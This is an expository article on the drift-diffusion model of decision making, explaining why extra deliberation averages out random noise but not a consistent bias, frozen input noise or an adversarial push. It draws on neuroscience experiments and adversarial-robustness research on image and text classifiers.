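# Noise, Systematic Bias and the Limits of Longer Deliberation in Brains and AI Models

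## Deciding from noisy evidence

When an input is designed to mislead a person or an AI model, whether more time to think helps depends on the kind of error. Random errors tend to cancel as a decision maker gathers more evidence, but an error that always pushes in the same direction does not. Since the 1940s, statisticians, psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how random errors cancel. Their main tool is the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical description of choice in which noisy evidence adds up until there is enough to act on.

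Adversarial perturbations are changes that an attacker makes to an input to produce a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change may be a faint pattern across the pixels that a person hardly notices but that makes image-recognition software report a cat as a dog. In text, it may be a string of words that the attacker adds to a question. Whether extra time protects AI against these attacks has become a practical question because of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A longer chain takes more computation.

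"More time" means different things in different cases. A person watching a moving display takes in new evidence at every moment, while a language model answering a fixed question takes in nothing new. Its operators can run it again on the same text and combine the answers, or let it carry out further steps of computation. The drift-diffusion model describes the intake of new evidence, and its results apply to these other two cases only to the extent that the errors there behave like the errors in a moving display.

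### The random-dot task

Much of the research uses the same experiment, in which an observer watches dots on a dark screen and judges whether the motion is to the left or the right. Some of the dots step together in one direction, and a computer replots the others at random positions. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, showed the dots in a circular window five degrees of visual angle across, about the width of three fingers at arm's length. The strength of the motion, called its coherence, is the probability that a dot moves with the others instead of jumping to a random position. In their main experiment it ranged from 0 to 51.2 per cent. Observers answered by looking at a target on the left or the right as soon as they had decided, and the computer recorded their choice and how long they took.

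When 51.2 per cent of the dots move together, the direction is obvious. At 3.2 per cent the screen looks much like static, and a viewer who glances at it once may well see the wrong direction, because the random dots can drift that way for a moment. At 0 per cent all the dots move at random, so there is no right answer.

Monkeys can also learn the task, which lets researchers record from the brain while the decision forms. *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making* (Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues, 2003) compares two versions of the task, which have different formulas for accuracy. In the reaction-time version, the animal answers whenever it is ready. In the fixed-duration version, the experimenter chooses how long the dots stay on, usually one or two seconds, and the animal answers afterwards.

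### From momentary evidence to a choice

A short slice of one trial, a few hundredths of a second long, supplies a little momentary evidence for one direction over the other. In monkeys this evidence comes largely from area MT, a region of the visual cortex where each neuron fires faster when motion runs in its preferred direction. Subtracting the firing of the neurons that prefer leftward motion from the firing of those that prefer rightward motion gives a positive result when the evidence favours "right". Mazurek and colleagues describe these responses as evanescent. They fluctuate with each passing dot, so a decision based on any one slice would be a poor one.

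Something therefore has to keep a running total. Ratcliff (1978), in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval*, drew the simplest picture of how that could work, for a different task, in which people judge whether a word was on a list they had memorised. A counter compares the features of the word with those of a stored item. It goes up by one for each match and down by one for each mismatch, and the comparison ends at an upper limit (the item matches) or a lower one (it does not). The path of such a counter is a random walk. Make its steps ever smaller and more frequent and the walk becomes a continuous process, a diffusion:

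dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the running total, with positive values favouring the correct answer, and dx is its change over a tiny interval dt. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence moves the total towards the correct answer. The noise s sets the size of the random variation around that average, and dW is drawn afresh for each interval from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. In the dot task, v rises with coherence. Palmer and colleagues assumed that v is proportional to coherence, then checked this by fitting a power law to the data. The estimated exponent was 1.1 ± 0.1, close to the value of 1 that exact proportionality would give.

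The model also needs a stopping rule. It has a bound at +a for the correct answer and another at −a for the wrong one, and the decision maker chooses the answer whose bound the total reaches first. The total starts at zero, midway between the bounds, unless the decision maker leans towards one answer before any evidence arrives, in which case it starts z closer to that answer's bound.

Measured response time includes the time the eyes need to encode the dots and the muscles need to respond, as well as the time spent weighing evidence. Researchers call the encoding and movement delays non-decision time and add them to the model's decision time to predict response time. Palmer and colleagues estimated non-decision time at 347 milliseconds on average across six observers, a large part of responses that often took well under a second.

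For each observer, Palmer and colleagues adjusted three numbers (the bound, the non-decision time and the sensitivity of drift to coherence) to match eleven data points. The fit was good, but a good fit with adjustable numbers is weak evidence on its own. Their better test relied on the model's rule that speed and accuracy cannot vary separately. As coherence rises, accuracy climbs from chance to perfect and response time falls from its longest to its shortest. In the model, the coherence at the halfway point for time is about 3.5 times the coherence at the halfway point for accuracy for every observer. When the researchers dropped that constraint and estimated the ratio from the data, they got 3.4 ± 0.2.

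### What extra time buys

Suppose first that the experimenter fixes the viewing time at T and that no bounds interrupt the total. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the result. After time T the total has a normal distribution with mean vT and standard deviation s√T, and the answer is right whenever the total lies above zero. So

accuracy = Φ(v√T/s)

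where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

The square root comes from the way random errors add. Over four seconds the signal contributes four times what it contributes in one second. The noise contributes only twice as much, because upward and downward errors partly cancel. With v = s = 1, accuracy is about 0.69 after a quarter of a unit of time, 0.84 after one unit and 0.98 after four. The returns diminish, but they have no ceiling: any drift above zero, however weak, brings accuracy as close to 1 as one likes if the viewing lasts long enough. (With v below zero, the same formula takes accuracy towards 0.)

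When the decision maker chooses when to stop, the bounds at +a and −a govern both accuracy and time:

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from zero. The time formula follows from the accuracy formula in two steps. If P is the accuracy, the total at the moment of decision is +a with probability P and −a with probability 1 − P, so its average is a(2P − 1), which equals a tanh(va/s²). Dividing this average by the drift rate v gives the mean decision time, (a/v) tanh(va/s²). As v shrinks to zero, the mean time approaches a²/s², so a decision maker who watches pure static still reaches a bound and commits, with a 50 per cent chance of being "right".

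Raising the bound makes decisions slower and more accurate, and lowering it does the reverse. This is the speed-accuracy tradeoff. The table below shows it, again with v = s = 1. The last column gives the fixed viewing time needed for the same accuracy.

| Bound a | Accuracy | Mean decision time | Fixed viewing time for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.39 |
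| 2 | 0.98 | 1.93 | 4.40 |

Doubling the bound from 0.5 to 1 raises accuracy by fifteen percentage points and adds about half a unit of time. Doubling it again raises accuracy by ten points and adds more than twice as much time as the first doubling.

People can move the bound on request. In a second experiment, Palmer and colleagues asked two observers to aim for an average response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest displays. From the fastest instruction to the slowest, the estimated bound, in units of the noise, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, the implied decision time for the weakest motion rose from 0.25 to 1.7 seconds, and accuracy improved. Both observers had co-written the paper, so the experiment is more a careful demonstration than a survey of human behaviour. The model also fit less well than before. The ratio that should have been 3.5 averaged 3.0, and sensitivity fell slightly,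 from 28 to 25, as the instructed time grew. The researchers suggest that people may integrate evidence less effectively over longer periods. If so, real observers gain a little less from extra time than the formulas predict, even when the evidence is unbiased.

Speed and accuracy therefore have to be interpreted together. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) separate two causes of a slow answer. A harder stimulus lowers the quality of the evidence, while an instruction to be accurate raises the amount of evidence a person requires. Older adults respond more slowly than younger ones when they judge whether a string of letters is a word, and psychologists had taken this as a sign of mental decline. Parker and Ramsey (2023) recount in *What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* that fits of the model instead attributed the difference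 to caution, because the older adults set higher bounds and so required more evidence before answering.

A decision maker may also have time and not use it. The monkeys that Mazurek and colleagues discuss took about 680 milliseconds to respond in the reaction-time version, and part of that was non-decision time. In the fixed-duration version they saw the dots for a full second, roughly double the useful viewing time. By the square-root rule, the signal-to-noise ratio should have improved by a factor of about √2, but it did not improve, and accuracy was slightly lower. Mazurek and colleagues favour the explanation that the monkeys accumulated evidence until they reached a bound in both versions and ignored any later dots. Recordings fit this explanation. On fixed-duration trials, activity in the neurons that seemed to carry the running total rose at first, then levelled off while the dots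 were still moving. The T in the formula is the time the decision maker spends accumulating evidence, which can be much shorter than the time available.

### Wald's test and its descendants

The bounded total was a statistical method before it was a theory of the brain. During the Second World War, two statisticians, Abraham Wald and George Barnard, independently worked out how to test a hypothesis without fixing the number of observations in advance. Wald published the method, now called the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). For example, an inspector might use it to decide whether a batch of goods is sound or faulty. After testing each item, the inspector calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the batch were sound than if it were faulty. The inspector accepts the batch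 if the ratio is high enough, rejects it if the ratio is low enough, and otherwise tests another item.

Each new observation multiplies the likelihood ratio by some factor, which adds a positive or negative amount to its logarithm. The logarithm therefore moves up and down in steps between two limits, as Ratcliff's counter does. In the dot task, suppose that the evidence y in a time slice of length dt is normal with variance s²dt, and that its mean is +v dt if the dots move right and −v dt if they move left. The log likelihood ratio for that slice is then 2vy/s². Summed over all slices, the log likelihood ratio is the running total of the evidence, x, multiplied by the constant 2v/s².

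This explains the accuracy formula. If both directions were equally likely at the start, the log odds in favour of the chosen answer are 2va/s² when the total reaches the bound a. This corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²)). For v = s = a = 1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent. A bound therefore sets a fixed level of confidence, which is justified only if the evidence has the distribution that the decision maker assumes.

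Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test, under either hypothesis. In the table above, a decision maker with bounds needs 0.76 units of time on average to reach 88 per cent accuracy, against 1.39 for one who always watches for the same period. The decision maker with bounds saves time by stopping early when the evidence happens to be clear and watching for longer only when it is not.

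The theorem establishes optimality only in a limited sense. It concerns average decision time, so a single trial can still run long. It does not determine where the bounds should go, which depends on the penalties for errors and delays. It also covers only a choice between two fully specified alternatives. An observer who faces easy and hard displays in random order, as in the experiments of Palmer and colleagues, does not know v on a given trial. The proof does not extend to that situation without further work.

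In *Models for Choice-Reaction Time* (1960), Stone brought Wald's procedure into psychology and used it to relate the mean and variance of people's decision times to their error rates in two-choice tasks. Ratcliff (1978) developed the idea into a general theory with continuous evidence and predicted the whole distribution of response times, including its long tail of slow answers. He let the drift vary from trial to trial because accuracy would otherwise have had no ceiling. Bogacz and colleagues later compared six models of two-choice decisions, several built to resemble neural circuits, and showed that all but one reduce to the drift-diffusion model under suitable conditions. The drift-diffusion model is therefore a reasonable starting point even for someone who doubts that brains compute likelihood ratios.

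Around 2000, Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen were among the neuroscientists who began to interpret the firing of neurons in these terms. The best-known candidate for where the brain keeps the running total is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps plan eye movements. Mazurek and colleagues describe the average firing of 54 LIP neurons in the reaction-time task. Firing rose faster when the motion was stronger, but before an eye movement to the target that a neuron represented, it reached about the same level regardless of motion strength, as a common bound would require. Their simulation, in which LIP adds up the difference between opposing groups of MT neurons, reproduced this pattern. However, the simulated errors were faster than correct answers, which was not true of the monkeys' errors.

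Experiments that change the evidence during a trial give more direct support for accumulation. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* describes one in which monkeys did the dot task. On half of the trials, the experimenters added a tenth-of-a-second pulse of weak motion toward one side at a random moment. The pulses influenced both the monkeys' choices and their response times, as expected if the monkeys were adding up evidence as it came in.

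### The assumption about noise

All of these results assume that the noise is independent from moment to moment and has mean zero. Because the noise is independent, the spread of the total grows as √T while the signal grows as T. If the noise took one random value at the start of a trial and kept it, the spread would grow as fast as the signal, and an observer would gain nothing by watching longer. If the noise had a nonzero mean, that mean would act as part of the drift, and its contribution to the total would grow as T, like the signal.

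In the random-dot task, the experimenter comes close to guaranteeing both conditions. The computer chooses anew on every frame which dots move together and scatters the rest with no preference for left or right, so a misleading flicker in one frame has no tendency to recur in the next. There is no such guarantee for noise in the observer's own neurons, or for a photograph or a paragraph of text, which stays the same however long anyone looks at it.

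## Random noise and a consistent shift

If an attacker's alteration to a photograph favours the wrong answer at every moment, its effect on a decision maker who adds up evidence follows in five steps:

1. The decision maker adds up momentary evidence and chooses according to the total.
2. Over a time T, the signal adds vT to the total, while independent noise spreads the total by only s√T.
3. The attack adds a constant push u against the correct answer at every moment.
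4. Over the same time, the push takes uT away from the total, so it grows as fast as the signal does.
5. More time therefore separates the signal from the noise, but it does not separate the signal from the push.

The square-root rule for noise holds well over short periods. In *Temporal Integration of Auditory Information Is Invariant to Temporal Grouping Cues*, five listeners judged sequences of tone bursts whose length the experimenters controlled. Accuracy passed 99 per cent within a second for the clearest sequences, and kept rising with length for less clear ones. No real observer can follow the rule indefinitely, since unlimited time would then make any target infinitely visible. The model of eye movements in *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy* avoids that result by letting older evidence fade. Fading shrinks both the signal and the consistent shift, so it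 limits how much extra time helps without changing which of the two is larger.

### Can anything push at a constant rate?

The push u is a drift shift, which psychologists already use to describe people's leanings. *Evidence accumulation during self-referential social processing captures social functioning and psychopathology dimensions* (Lasagna et al.) models how people judge whether a face is looking at them. The drift in this model is a fixed bias towards one answer plus a part that depends on the strength of the gaze signal. A drift shift differs from a head start, which is added once, before the evidence arrives, and so matters less as T grows.

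A more direct test is to create a consistent shift inside the brain. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, had two monkeys judge the direction of moving dots. On half of the trials, a weak electric current throughout the motion stimulated neurons that preferred one of the two directions, in area MT or the related area MST. Over 63 sites and about 53,000 trials, the current made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often, as though more of the dots were moving that way. A drift-diffusion model reproduced the choices by treating the current as a constant addition to the drift, plus a little extra noise. The addition to the drift was estimated to equal the effect of about 11 per cent coherence. On that estimate, a current favouring "right" should outweigh leftward motion at 3.2 per cent coherence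 but not at 25.6 per cent.

A push does not always keep growing. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to silence small clusters of MT neurons, which should push the total away from the direction those neurons prefer. On brief trials early in a session, it shifted choices away from that direction by the equivalent of 4.7 per cent coherence. When the dots and the light lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds, the shift was only 0.6 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, although the light suppressed the neurons to a similar degree. The researchers suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that later stages of the brain detected that the silenced neurons were unreliable and relied on others instead. If they are right, the extra time helped because the brain changed which evidence it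 used, not because the push averaged away. The shifts from electrical stimulation did not fade in this way. Whether a push grows as uT therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of interference.

### Three cases

When the push is constant, the total moves at the net rate v − u. The accuracy formula for a fixed viewing time becomes

accuracy = Φ((v − u)√T/s)

and the effect of extra time depends on whether v − u is positive, zero or negative. With v = s = 1, the formula gives:

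| Push u | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 4 | Accuracy at T = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.84 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

If u is smaller than v, accuracy still approaches 1, but more slowly. Accuracy reaches Φ(k) when (v − u)√T/s = k, which takes a time of k²s²/(v − u)², compared with k²s²/v² without the attack. The attack therefore multiplies the time by (v/(v − u))². This factor is 4 when the push is half as strong as the signal, 100 when it is nine-tenths as strong, and 10,000 when it is 99 per cent as strong. A decision maker with a deadline will in practice run out of time long before the push equals the signal.

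If u equals v, the two cancel and the total contains nothing but noise. Accuracy stays at chance however long the decision maker watches.

If u exceeds v, the total drifts towards the wrong answer, and more time makes accuracy worse. In the bottom row of the table, noise carries the total to the correct side on 31 per cent of trials at T = 1. By T = 16 the noise has mostly averaged out, and only 2 per cent of the answers are right.

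Longer processing never removes the shift from the evidence, but the choice can still be reliable. The slogan that time cures noise but not bias is therefore misleading about the choice, although it is true of the evidence. With u = 0.5, the shift has subtracted half a unit from the total by T = 1 and eight units by T = 16, so the absolute error keeps growing. The answer is still right 98 per cent of the time at T = 16, because the signal has by then added sixteen units.

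Real collections of inputs mix strong and weak signals, so the same push can be weaker than some signals and stronger than others. For example, half of the inputs in a set might have v = 2 and half v = 0.5, with s = 1 and a push of u = 1 on all of them. As T increases from 1 to 16, accuracy on the strong inputs rises from 0.84 to almost 1, accuracy on the weak inputs falls from 0.31 to 0.02, and average accuracy falls from 0.57 to 0.51. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that time made little difference, even though it helped on half of the inputs and hurt on the other half. As T grows without limit, accuracy on any such set approaches the share of inputs whose signal is stronger than the push.

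### More noise or less signal

An attacker could also make the evidence noisier without favouring either answer. The time needed to reach a given accuracy, k²s²/v², grows with the square of the noise, so doubling s makes the decision take four times as long. A push of half the signal also quadruples the time, so the table's row for u = 0.5 also applies to an attack that doubles the noise and adds no push.

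The two attacks have different effects as they get stronger. With ten times the noise, deliberation takes a hundred times as long to reach the same accuracy, but accuracy still approaches 1 given enough time, and no amount of unbiased noise can lower it below 0.5. A push lowers accuracy to 0.5 when u equals v, and with any stronger push, longer deliberation reduces accuracy further.

Noise and a consistent push also affect speed differently when the decision maker chooses when to stop. Without an attack, v = s = a = 1 gives an accuracy of 0.88 and a mean decision time of 0.76. Doubling the noise lowers accuracy to 0.62 and shortens the mean time to 0.24, because a more erratic total reaches one of the bounds sooner. A push of 0.5 lowers accuracy to 0.73 and lengthens the mean time to 0.92. The decision maker can restore accuracy to 0.88 by raising the bound to 4 against the noise or to 2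 against the push. In either case, the mean time becomes 3.05, four times the original.

People may not raise the bound when the evidence gets noisier. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) randomly varied the coherence of the dots from one video frame to the next while keeping its average fixed. One monkey and three people answered faster on these displays, most clearly when the motion was weak. Accuracy fell so little that the drop was detectable only when the researchers pooled the data from all their tasks. The observers could have recovered some of that accuracy by taking longer. Allowing the model a separate bound for the noisier displays improved its fit too little to justify the extra parameter.

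Software designers sometimes add noise on purpose. In *DDDM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a classifier up to 25 times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time, and added up the outputs until one answer reached 99 per cent probability. The random switching is meant to disrupt attacks designed to fool the classifier, and adding up the outputs is meant to restore the accuracy lost to the switching. For images of handwritten digits under one attack, a single noisy run was right 85.4 per cent of the time and the combined answer 97.9 per cent. For small colour photographs under a different attack, the figures were 35.9 and 36.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues think the switching added too little randomness to the larger network that classified the photographs. If so, the runs mostly repeated one another, combining them removed little noise,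 and most of the remaining errors were the same from run to run.

Another of their results is harder to explain. When an attacked classifier judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, it was right on 22.1 per cent of single noisy runs, and accumulation raised this to 86.8 per cent. An ordinary majority vote could not produce that increase, because if the average share of correct runs is 22.1 per cent, the correct answer can win at least half of the runs on no more than 44 per cent of the reviews. The attack, which searches for damaging changes by querying the classifier, may have selected wordings that happened to fool one noisy run but did not fool later ones. The consistent shift towards the wrong answer would then be much weaker than the 22.1 per cent figure suggests.

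### Choosing and estimating

A consistent shift biases an estimate, but it may not change a choice between two answers, because the choice depends only on which side of a line the total falls. For example, a clerk might check a 1,100-gram parcel against a postal limit of 1,000 grams, using a faulty scale that reads 50 grams light on average and has a random error of 100 grams (one standard deviation) on each weighing. The clerk weighs the parcel n times and averages the readings.

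Write b for the bias of the scale and σ for the size of its random error. The average of n readings is off by b plus the average of n random errors, which has mean zero and variance σ²/n. Squaring the total error and taking its expected value removes the cross term and leaves

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

More readings shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the first. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 112 grams after one reading, 71 after four and 56 after sixteen, and it never falls below 50.

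If the clerk only has to decide whether the parcel is over the limit, the same readings are much more useful. The parcel is 100 grams over and the scale reads 50 grams light, which corresponds to u = 0.5 and v = s = 1. The clerk is right 69 per cent of the time after one reading, 84 per cent after four and 98 per cent after sixteen, even though the estimated weight still contains the full 50-gram bias. If the scale read 150 grams light, repeated weighing would instead convince the clerk that the parcel was within the limit.

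Stimulating the brain has a similar effect on estimates. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, applying a current to area MT shifted monkeys' reports of motion direction to midway between the true direction and the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. Such a shift makes a report of the exact direction wrong, though a judgement of left or right could still be correct.

### Confident error

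An attack also makes a decision maker overconfident if they know v and s but not that an attack is under way. On reaching the bound a, they claim the accuracy that would hold without the push, but their real probability of being right is 1/(1 + exp(−2(v − u)a/s²)). With v = s = a = 1 and u = 1.5, they claim 88 per cent accuracy and are right 27 per cent of the time. If they are more careful and raise the bound to 2, their claimed accuracy rises to 98 per cent and their real accuracy falls to 12 per cent.

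The effect is even larger with a fixed viewing time. For the same push of 1.5, the average total implies odds in favour of the wrong answer of about 2.7 to 1 at T = 1, about 55 to 1 at T = 4 and almost nine million to 1 at T = 16.

Fetsch and colleagues used bets to measure the monkeys' confidence. On a random half of the trials in the stimulation experiment, they offered a third target that gave a smaller but certain reward. Without the current, the monkeys took this sure bet most often when the motion was weak or brief. The current shifted the patterns of both choices and bets, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.87 across the 63 sites. The monkeys took the sure bet less often when the current agreed with the dots and more often when it opposed them. They did not take it more often overall, as they might have if the current had simply made them unsure. A current about ten times stronger,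 which activated neurons with mixed preferences, did make them take the sure bet more often, so they were able to express doubt this way.

A decision maker's own doubt is therefore an unreliable sign of bias. As a bias against the correct answer grows, confidence falls until the bias roughly balances the signal. If the bias grows further, confidence rises again, but in the wrong answer, so doubt can reveal a bias about as strong as the signal but not a much stronger one.

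Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, asked six people to report which way dots were moving and how certain they were with a single eye movement. People were more certain when the motion was stronger and when they answered faster, even when they were wrong. To test whether time itself mattered, the researchers sometimes played a short stretch of the dots backwards, cancelling the evidence that had just arrived. Responses took about 220 milliseconds longer and people were less certain, but accuracy did not measurably change. People seem to treat a slow decision as a sign that the question was hard.

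This habit leaves the decision maker vulnerable to a strong push, which produces errors quickly. With v = s = a = 1 and u = 3, the decision maker is wrong 98 per cent of the time and takes a mean of 0.48 units to decide, compared with 0.76 units when nothing interferes. Adversarial images may have a similar effect. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that people responded faster to the groups of images in which the perturbation biased their choices more.

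Extra noise inflates confidence too. In experiments by Zylberberg and colleagues, a second monkey turned down the sure bet more often on the noisier displays, and three people rated themselves more certain of their answers. An observer could in principle have used the displays' statistics to tell the noisy ones from the ordinary ones with 90 per cent accuracy, but the data best fit observers who did not adjust for the extra noise. This overconfidence is milder than the kind created by a strong push in one direction, because an answer based on a real signal and unbiased noise is still right more often than not.

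### Bias, signal and an outside standard

A critic can object that v and u are the same kind of quantity. Both are average rates at which evidence moves the total, and the formulas contain only their difference. Gold and Shadlen (2007) compare sensory activity to hair at a crime scene, which is evidence only if it bears on some hypothesis. By the same reasoning, calling one part of the drift "signal" and another "bias" requires a standard of truth from outside the evidence.

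A control in the stimulation experiment by Fetsch and colleagues supports the critic's point. In 42 sessions, they added motion to the dots, always in one direction, instead of stimulating the brain. They still rewarded the monkeys according to the dots' original direction. The monkeys' choices and bets shifted much as they had under electrical stimulation. When the added motion outweighed the original, a monkey that correctly reported the stronger motion on the screen got no juice. Whether the added motion counts as signal or bias therefore depends on whether choices are judged against the screen or the rewards.

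The objection is correct, and it strengthens the central argument. A display of rightward dots with v = 1, under a leftward push of 1.5, produces totals with the same distribution as an undisturbed display of leftward dots with a drift of 0.5. No method of analysing the total can distinguish the two, however long it runs. Wald's test would still need the fewest observations on average to reach a decision, but the decision would be wrong. To do better, the decision maker needs information from outside the total, such as feedback on past answers, a second source with different errors, or knowledge of how the attack works. The stimulated monkeys received feedback through rewards, and they developed a bias against the direction that the current favoured. But the bias affected every trial, including those without the current, so they avoided some errors and made others.

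The distinction is still useful despite this objection, because in many cases the outside standard is clear. A better scale would show the parcel's true weight, and a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an attacker alters its pixels. To test whether extra time helps, an experimenter must use such a standard to fix the right answer in advance. When people dispute the standard, the formulas cannot settle the dispute. For example, if a reader's opinion shifts steadily as they think about a one-sided essay, either a good argument or a misleading one could equally explain the shift.

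## Errors fixed in the input

An input can push a decision in the same direction from start to finish even if no attacker has altered it. One cause is frozen noise, which is random error fixed in a particular input, so that it is the same each time anyone processes that input. The grain in a photograph taken at night is an example. It appears because few particles of light reach each part of the sensor, and their number varies by chance. Averaging sixteen exposures of the same scene shrinks the grain to a quarter of its size, because the random variation is independent in each exposure. Averaging sixteen copies of one exposure leaves the grain unchanged, because every copy contains the same errors.

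The random-dot task provides something like a new sample with every frame, but a still image or a written question provides only one. If a typist entered 1,300 instead of 1,800, the wrong number is there at every reading, and a careful reader will use it just as a hasty one does. For that one input, the error acts like a constant push u.

Looking at the photograph for longer can still help, because the viewer's neurons add noise that varies from moment to moment. How much it helps depends on how much of the error comes from the viewer rather than the picture.

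### New evidence and further processing

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, whatever a processor computes from an input alone contains no more information about the world than the input did. Suppose a camera blurs a number plate so badly that two different plates would have produced the same pixels. No software can work out from those pixels which plate it was, however long it runs. Software that seems to manage it must be using information from elsewhere, such as a list of cars registered nearby.

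The inequality limits how much information a processor could extract from its input, but it doesn't measure how much the processor has extracted so far. The number 391 determines its prime factors, so in the theorem's sense a question about them already contains the answer. Most people still need a minute of trial division to find 17 and 23, even though the work gives them no new information about the number. Similarly, a viewer who has glanced at a photograph, or a language model that has taken only a few steps on a hard question, may have used only a small part of the information in the input.

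When the input is fixed, more time can let a processor average out its own noise and carry out steps it has not yet done, but it cannot provide a new sample of the noise in the input.

### Presenting the same input twice

To find out how much error repeats, psychologists present exactly the same stimuli twice and count how often the observer gives the same answer. Green used this double-pass method for hearing in 1964, and Burgess and Colborne used it for vision in 1988. The total behind the observer's answer has a part V that depends on the stimulus and a part W that comes from internal noise. On the second pass V returns unchanged, while W takes a new random value. The correlation between the totals on the two passes is therefore the share of the variance that repeats:

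ρ = var(V) / (var(V) + var(W))

Researchers cannot see the totals, so they estimate ρ from the answers. Some answers would match even if errors fell at random. An observer who is right 80 per cent of the time would then give the same answer to both presentations on 68 per cent of trials (0.8² + 0.2²). Only agreement above that level suggests that errors repeat. The two passes can be close together. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, each block has 50 trials, and the last 25 repeat the first 25 in a new order.

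*How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* (White and Burge, 2025) is a large recent example. The researchers cut small patches from 98 stereo photographs of outdoor scenes, for which a laser had measured the true distance at every pixel. On each trial, an observer saw two patches for a quarter of a second each and judged whether the second was nearer or farther than the first. Three observers, two of them the researchers, each completed a set of 10,000 different trials twice, for 20,000 trials in total. No patch was repeated within a single pass through the set.

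For the observer whose results White and Burge present in detail, the correlation ρ averaged about 0.5, so the patches and the observer's internal noise contributed about equally to the variance. When the two answers are equally likely, a correlation of 0.5 means the observer gives the same answer on two-thirds of repeats, compared with half if internal noise alone determined the answers.

Bumpier surfaces made the task harder and the answers more repeatable. Each bumpy patch seems to have caused its own consistent error, making the observer see too much depth or too little. If bumps had only made it harder for the brain to match the two eyes' images, they should have added random variation and made the answers less repeatable. White and Burge then removed the depth variation from the patches by showing both eyes the same image, shifted to give the right overall depth. Errors became less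 frequent and less repeatable, and the difference between patches from bumpy and smooth places almost disappeared.

The balance varies by task. Neri (2010) made more than 400 estimates on 40 participants, in hearing and vision, and found that the standard deviation of internal noise was about 1.3 times that of the noise in the stimulus. That makes the repeatable share of the variance 1/(1 + 1.3²), or 37 per cent.

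*Internal and External Sources of Variability in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Ratcliff, Voskuilen and McKoon, 2017) applied the method to the drift-diffusion model. In five experiments that repeated stimuli, typically a hundred trials later, people agreed with their earlier answers more often than expected by chance. Critics objected that "noise" in such a model is only a convenient name for causes not yet identified. In *Estimating Systematic and Random Sources of Variability in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Ratcliff and Smith (2021) defended the results as strong evidence that the quality of the evidence entering a decision varies from trial to trial. The effect of extra time does not depend on whether "noise" is the right word. Averaging over presentations tends to cancel the effects of internal causes that change between them, even fully determined ones, but not the effect of a flaw in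 the stimulus, even one that arose by chance.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Frozen noise enters the drift-diffusion model as variation in the drift. On each input the total moves at a constant rate, but that rate differs between inputs, with a normal distribution of mean v and standard deviation η. After time T, the total has mean vT. Its variance has two parts, s²T from the noise that changes every moment and η²T² from the variation in drift, which multiplies the whole viewing time. So

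accuracy = Φ(vT/√(s²T + η²T²))

Dividing top and bottom by T gives Φ(v/√(s²/T + η²)). As T grows, s²/T vanishes and η² stays, so accuracy approaches Φ(v/η) and never passes it. With v = s = 1:

| Drift variability η | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

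In the row for η = 1, sixteen times the viewing time raises accuracy by seven percentage points, and unlimited viewing would add only one more. As with a push on inputs of mixed strength, the limit on accuracy is the share of inputs whose net drift is above zero. On the other 16 per cent, the frozen noise outweighs the signal.

Ratcliff let the drift vary to produce this ceiling on accuracy, and Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, note that accuracy levels off in this way in memory experiments. The same limit applies when the decision maker chooses when to stop, because raising the bound indefinitely has the same effect as viewing indefinitely.

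Answers become more consistent as accuracy approaches its ceiling. If all the variation in drift comes from the input, the repeatable share of the variance is η²T/(s² + η²T). With s = η = 1, this is 50 per cent at T = 1, 80 per cent at T = 4 and 94 per cent at T = 16. An observer who takes long enough will give nearly the same answers on both passes, including the wrong ones, so agreement between the passes is poor evidence that the answers are right.

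With frozen noise, even a push u weaker than the average signal v lowers long-run accuracy, whose limit becomes Φ((v − u)/η). For v = η = 1, a push of half the average signal lowers the limit from 0.84 to 0.69, because it reverses the answer on inputs whose signal was already weak. A push of 1.5 leaves the limit at 0.31 instead of zero, because on nearly a third of the inputs the frozen noise favours the correct answer strongly enough to overcome the attack.

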